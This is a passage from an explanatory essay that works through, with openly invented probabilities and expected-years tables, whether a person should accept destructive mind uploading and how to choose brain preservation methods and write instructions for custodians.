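The figures in this example are invented. Their purpose is to show which facts a decision depends on, and readers should substitute their own.

Surviving as an upload requires three things to go right, which *Replication Ethics* (2017) treats as separate questions. Suppose a patient gives these chances:

- 0.8 that the copy is faithful
- 0.6 that a faithful copy is conscious
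- 0.4 that a faithful, conscious copy is her.

Each chance applies only if the earlier conditions are met, so she can multiply the three chances: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.19. The last two alone multiply to 0.24, which is close to the 27.5% of philosophers who said a person survives uploading, although a share of votes isn't a probability.

Danaher warns that joining enough uncertain claims together can make almost anything look improbable. Including only conditions that could fail separately avoids this problem, and these three conditions meet that test.

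Suppose every year of life is equally good. A healthy woman expects 40 more years, and a dying man expects six months. A company offers each of them a destructive upload and promises a certain number of years in the computer.

| Years promised | Expected years (promised years × 0.192) | Healthy woman, who gives up 40 years | Dying man, who gives up half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | Refuses | Refuses |
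| 10 | 1.9 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 100 | 19.2 | Refuses | Accepts |
| 300 | 57.6 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1,000 | 192 | Accepts | Accepts |

The healthy woman should accept any offer above 208 years, and the dying man any offer above about two years and seven months. They have the same beliefs about identity and differ only in what they would lose. If they thought the chance of identity was 0.1 instead of 0.4, the thresholds would rise to 833 years for her and just over ten for him.

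The healthy woman could also live out her 40 years and upload at the end, though she might die suddenly or disease might ruin her brain first. If the offer is 1,000 years and she has a 90% chance of reaching the scanner in time, waiting gives her 40 + 0.9 × 192, or about 213 expected years, compared with 192 if she uploads now. If her chance is only 50%, waiting gives her 136, and uploading now is better. So a healthy person who likes these odds should usually try to improve her chances of a well-timed scan before she considers an early one.

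Treating every year as equally good also gives the company too much power, because it can persuade any customer, however doubtful, by promising more years. Even if she thought there was only a one in a thousand chance that the merged being would be her, an offer of 100,000 years would be enough.

Agar's point about lotteries suggests a correction. Suppose the first hundred years count in full, the next hundred count half as much, the next hundred a quarter, and so on. An endless life would then be worth 200 ordinary years, and 0.192 × 200 is 38.4. That is less than the healthy woman's 40, so she should refuse however long a life she is promised. The dying man should still accept any offer of more than a few years.

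The calculation also assumes that life in the computer would be good. Thornton and colleagues asked participants to rank 13 worries about uploading, and mental abuse or torture came first, ahead of being just a copy. Suppose there is a 5% chance that whoever controls the computer makes the upload's life so bad that each year cancels out 20 good ones. Each promised year is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05 good years, so even the dying man should refuse. McKenzie and colleagues note that this danger may worry people more if they believe the upload would be them. Believing uploading is survival therefore raises both the possible gain and the possible loss.

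### When there may be no fact to bet on

Some people think this kind of calculation makes no sense. In LessWrong's *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, a discussion of Agar's paper, one commenter gives the chance that you will "really go on" as an example of "a fundamentally confused question".

The objection is right about cases where there is no fact about whether the upload is you. A 40% chance of rain means that it will either rain or stay dry and that we don't know which. Without a fact about whether the upload is you, even someone who knew everything couldn't tell whether you had survived, so a bet on your survival could never be settled.

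But few people can be certain that there is no fact. The patient might divide her confidence like this: 0.4 that the upload would be her, 0.4 that it wouldn't, and 0.2 that there is no fact. If she treats the last possibility as death, her overall chance is still 0.192 and the healthy woman's threshold is 208 years. If she treats it as being as good as survival, the chance is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.288, and the threshold falls to 139 years.

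Calculation can't show which figure is right, but the choice often doesn't matter. At either figure, the healthy woman should refuse 100 years and accept 300, and the dying man should accept ten. The choice matters only for offers between 139 and 208 years, where her answer depends on how she values an outcome in which there is no fact about whether she survives. More careful estimates can't settle that, because she is deciding what to care about.

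Two theories need special treatment. If the no-self view is true, nobody survives until tomorrow whatever they choose, so survival gives no reason to prefer one option to another. A patient who gives that view a 10% chance should leave it out of the comparison instead of counting it as a 10% risk of death by uploading. If conventionalism is true, whether the upload will be her depends on how people will treat uploads, so she has to predict that, and she can influence it by persuading her family to treat the upload as her.

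### What a cautious person can do now

Nobody can upload a human brain today, so the first precaution is to avoid irreversible steps. A healthy person has no reason to let anyone destroy brain tissue to preserve its information, and a person considering an implant can ask whether surgeons could remove it later and whether she would depend on it by then.

People can already decide whether to have their brains preserved after death, and what instructions to leave. Under current law, preservation teams can't begin until a doctor has pronounced death. McKenzie and colleagues call conditions ideal when a standby team starts immediately, usually within ten minutes of the heart stopping. They asked when it would become impossible to trace at least 95% of the brain's synapses if cooling began within minutes. Most answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by some time between three hours and five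 days. The practitioners named distance from a team as one of the three most likely causes of failure, so where a person dies may matter more than her theory of identity.

The theory matters when someone has to choose a method of revival. The practitioners estimated the chance that each method would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025.

| Method | Average estimate | What happens to the brain | Theories on which you could survive |
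|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cell repair | 23% | Tiny machines repair the tissue in place | Most theories, if a person can survive a long pause |
| Molecular nanotechnology, with the original atoms | 53% for both versions | Machines take the brain apart and rebuild it from the same atoms | Psychological theories, and the brain view if a brain can survive being in pieces |
| Molecular nanotechnology, with new atoms | 53% for both versions | Machines scan the brain and build a duplicate | Psychological theories that allow transfer as information |
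| Whole brain emulation | 62% | A computer runs a model of it | The same theories, if the computer can be conscious |

The methods that practitioners think most likely to work are the ones that the fewest theories count as survival. Emulation has a 0.62 chance of working. If the patient thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the emulation would be conscious and a 0.4 chance that it would be her, her chance of survival is 0.62 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.15. Repair has only a 0.23 chance of working, but if she is 90% sure that it would preserve her, her chance of survival is 0.23 × 0.9, or about 0.21. A convinced patternist would still prefer emulation.

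She also has to choose how to be preserved. Freezing alone may damage the brain's structure. Aldehyde, a chemical fixative, holds the structure in place by linking its molecules together, but some in the field fear the links would rule out biological revival. Most of the practitioners thought molecular nanotechnology, if anyone ever develops it, could probably work with either method. McKenzie and colleagues report that most people favour keeping as much molecular detail as possible, because nobody knows which details a revival would need. Someone who holds the brain view has particular reason to ask whether the method leaves repair possible.

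Written instructions could then cover the following points:

- *The order of methods.* Someone unsure about identity might ask for repair first, rebuilding from the original atoms second, and emulation last or never.
- *When to use the last resort.* Slicing a brain for a scan ends any hope of repairing it. The instructions could allow a destructive scan only if the storage organisation is about to fail, or if experts conclude that repair will never work.
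- *The number of copies.* On several theories a second running copy would end the person's existence, so she could allow only one and say who may hold the file.
- *What counts as evidence.* Her custodians shouldn't treat cheerful reports from earlier uploads as proof that those people survived.
- *Care for whoever wakes up.* A conscious upload could suffer whether or not it was her, so she could set money aside for it, forbid experiments on it without its consent, and let it choose to be switched off.

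She should also explain her reasons, including which theories she takes seriously and how she would feel about being replaced by someone with her memories. Her custodians may have to choose among methods nobody has thought of yet, and a list of rules won't cover those.
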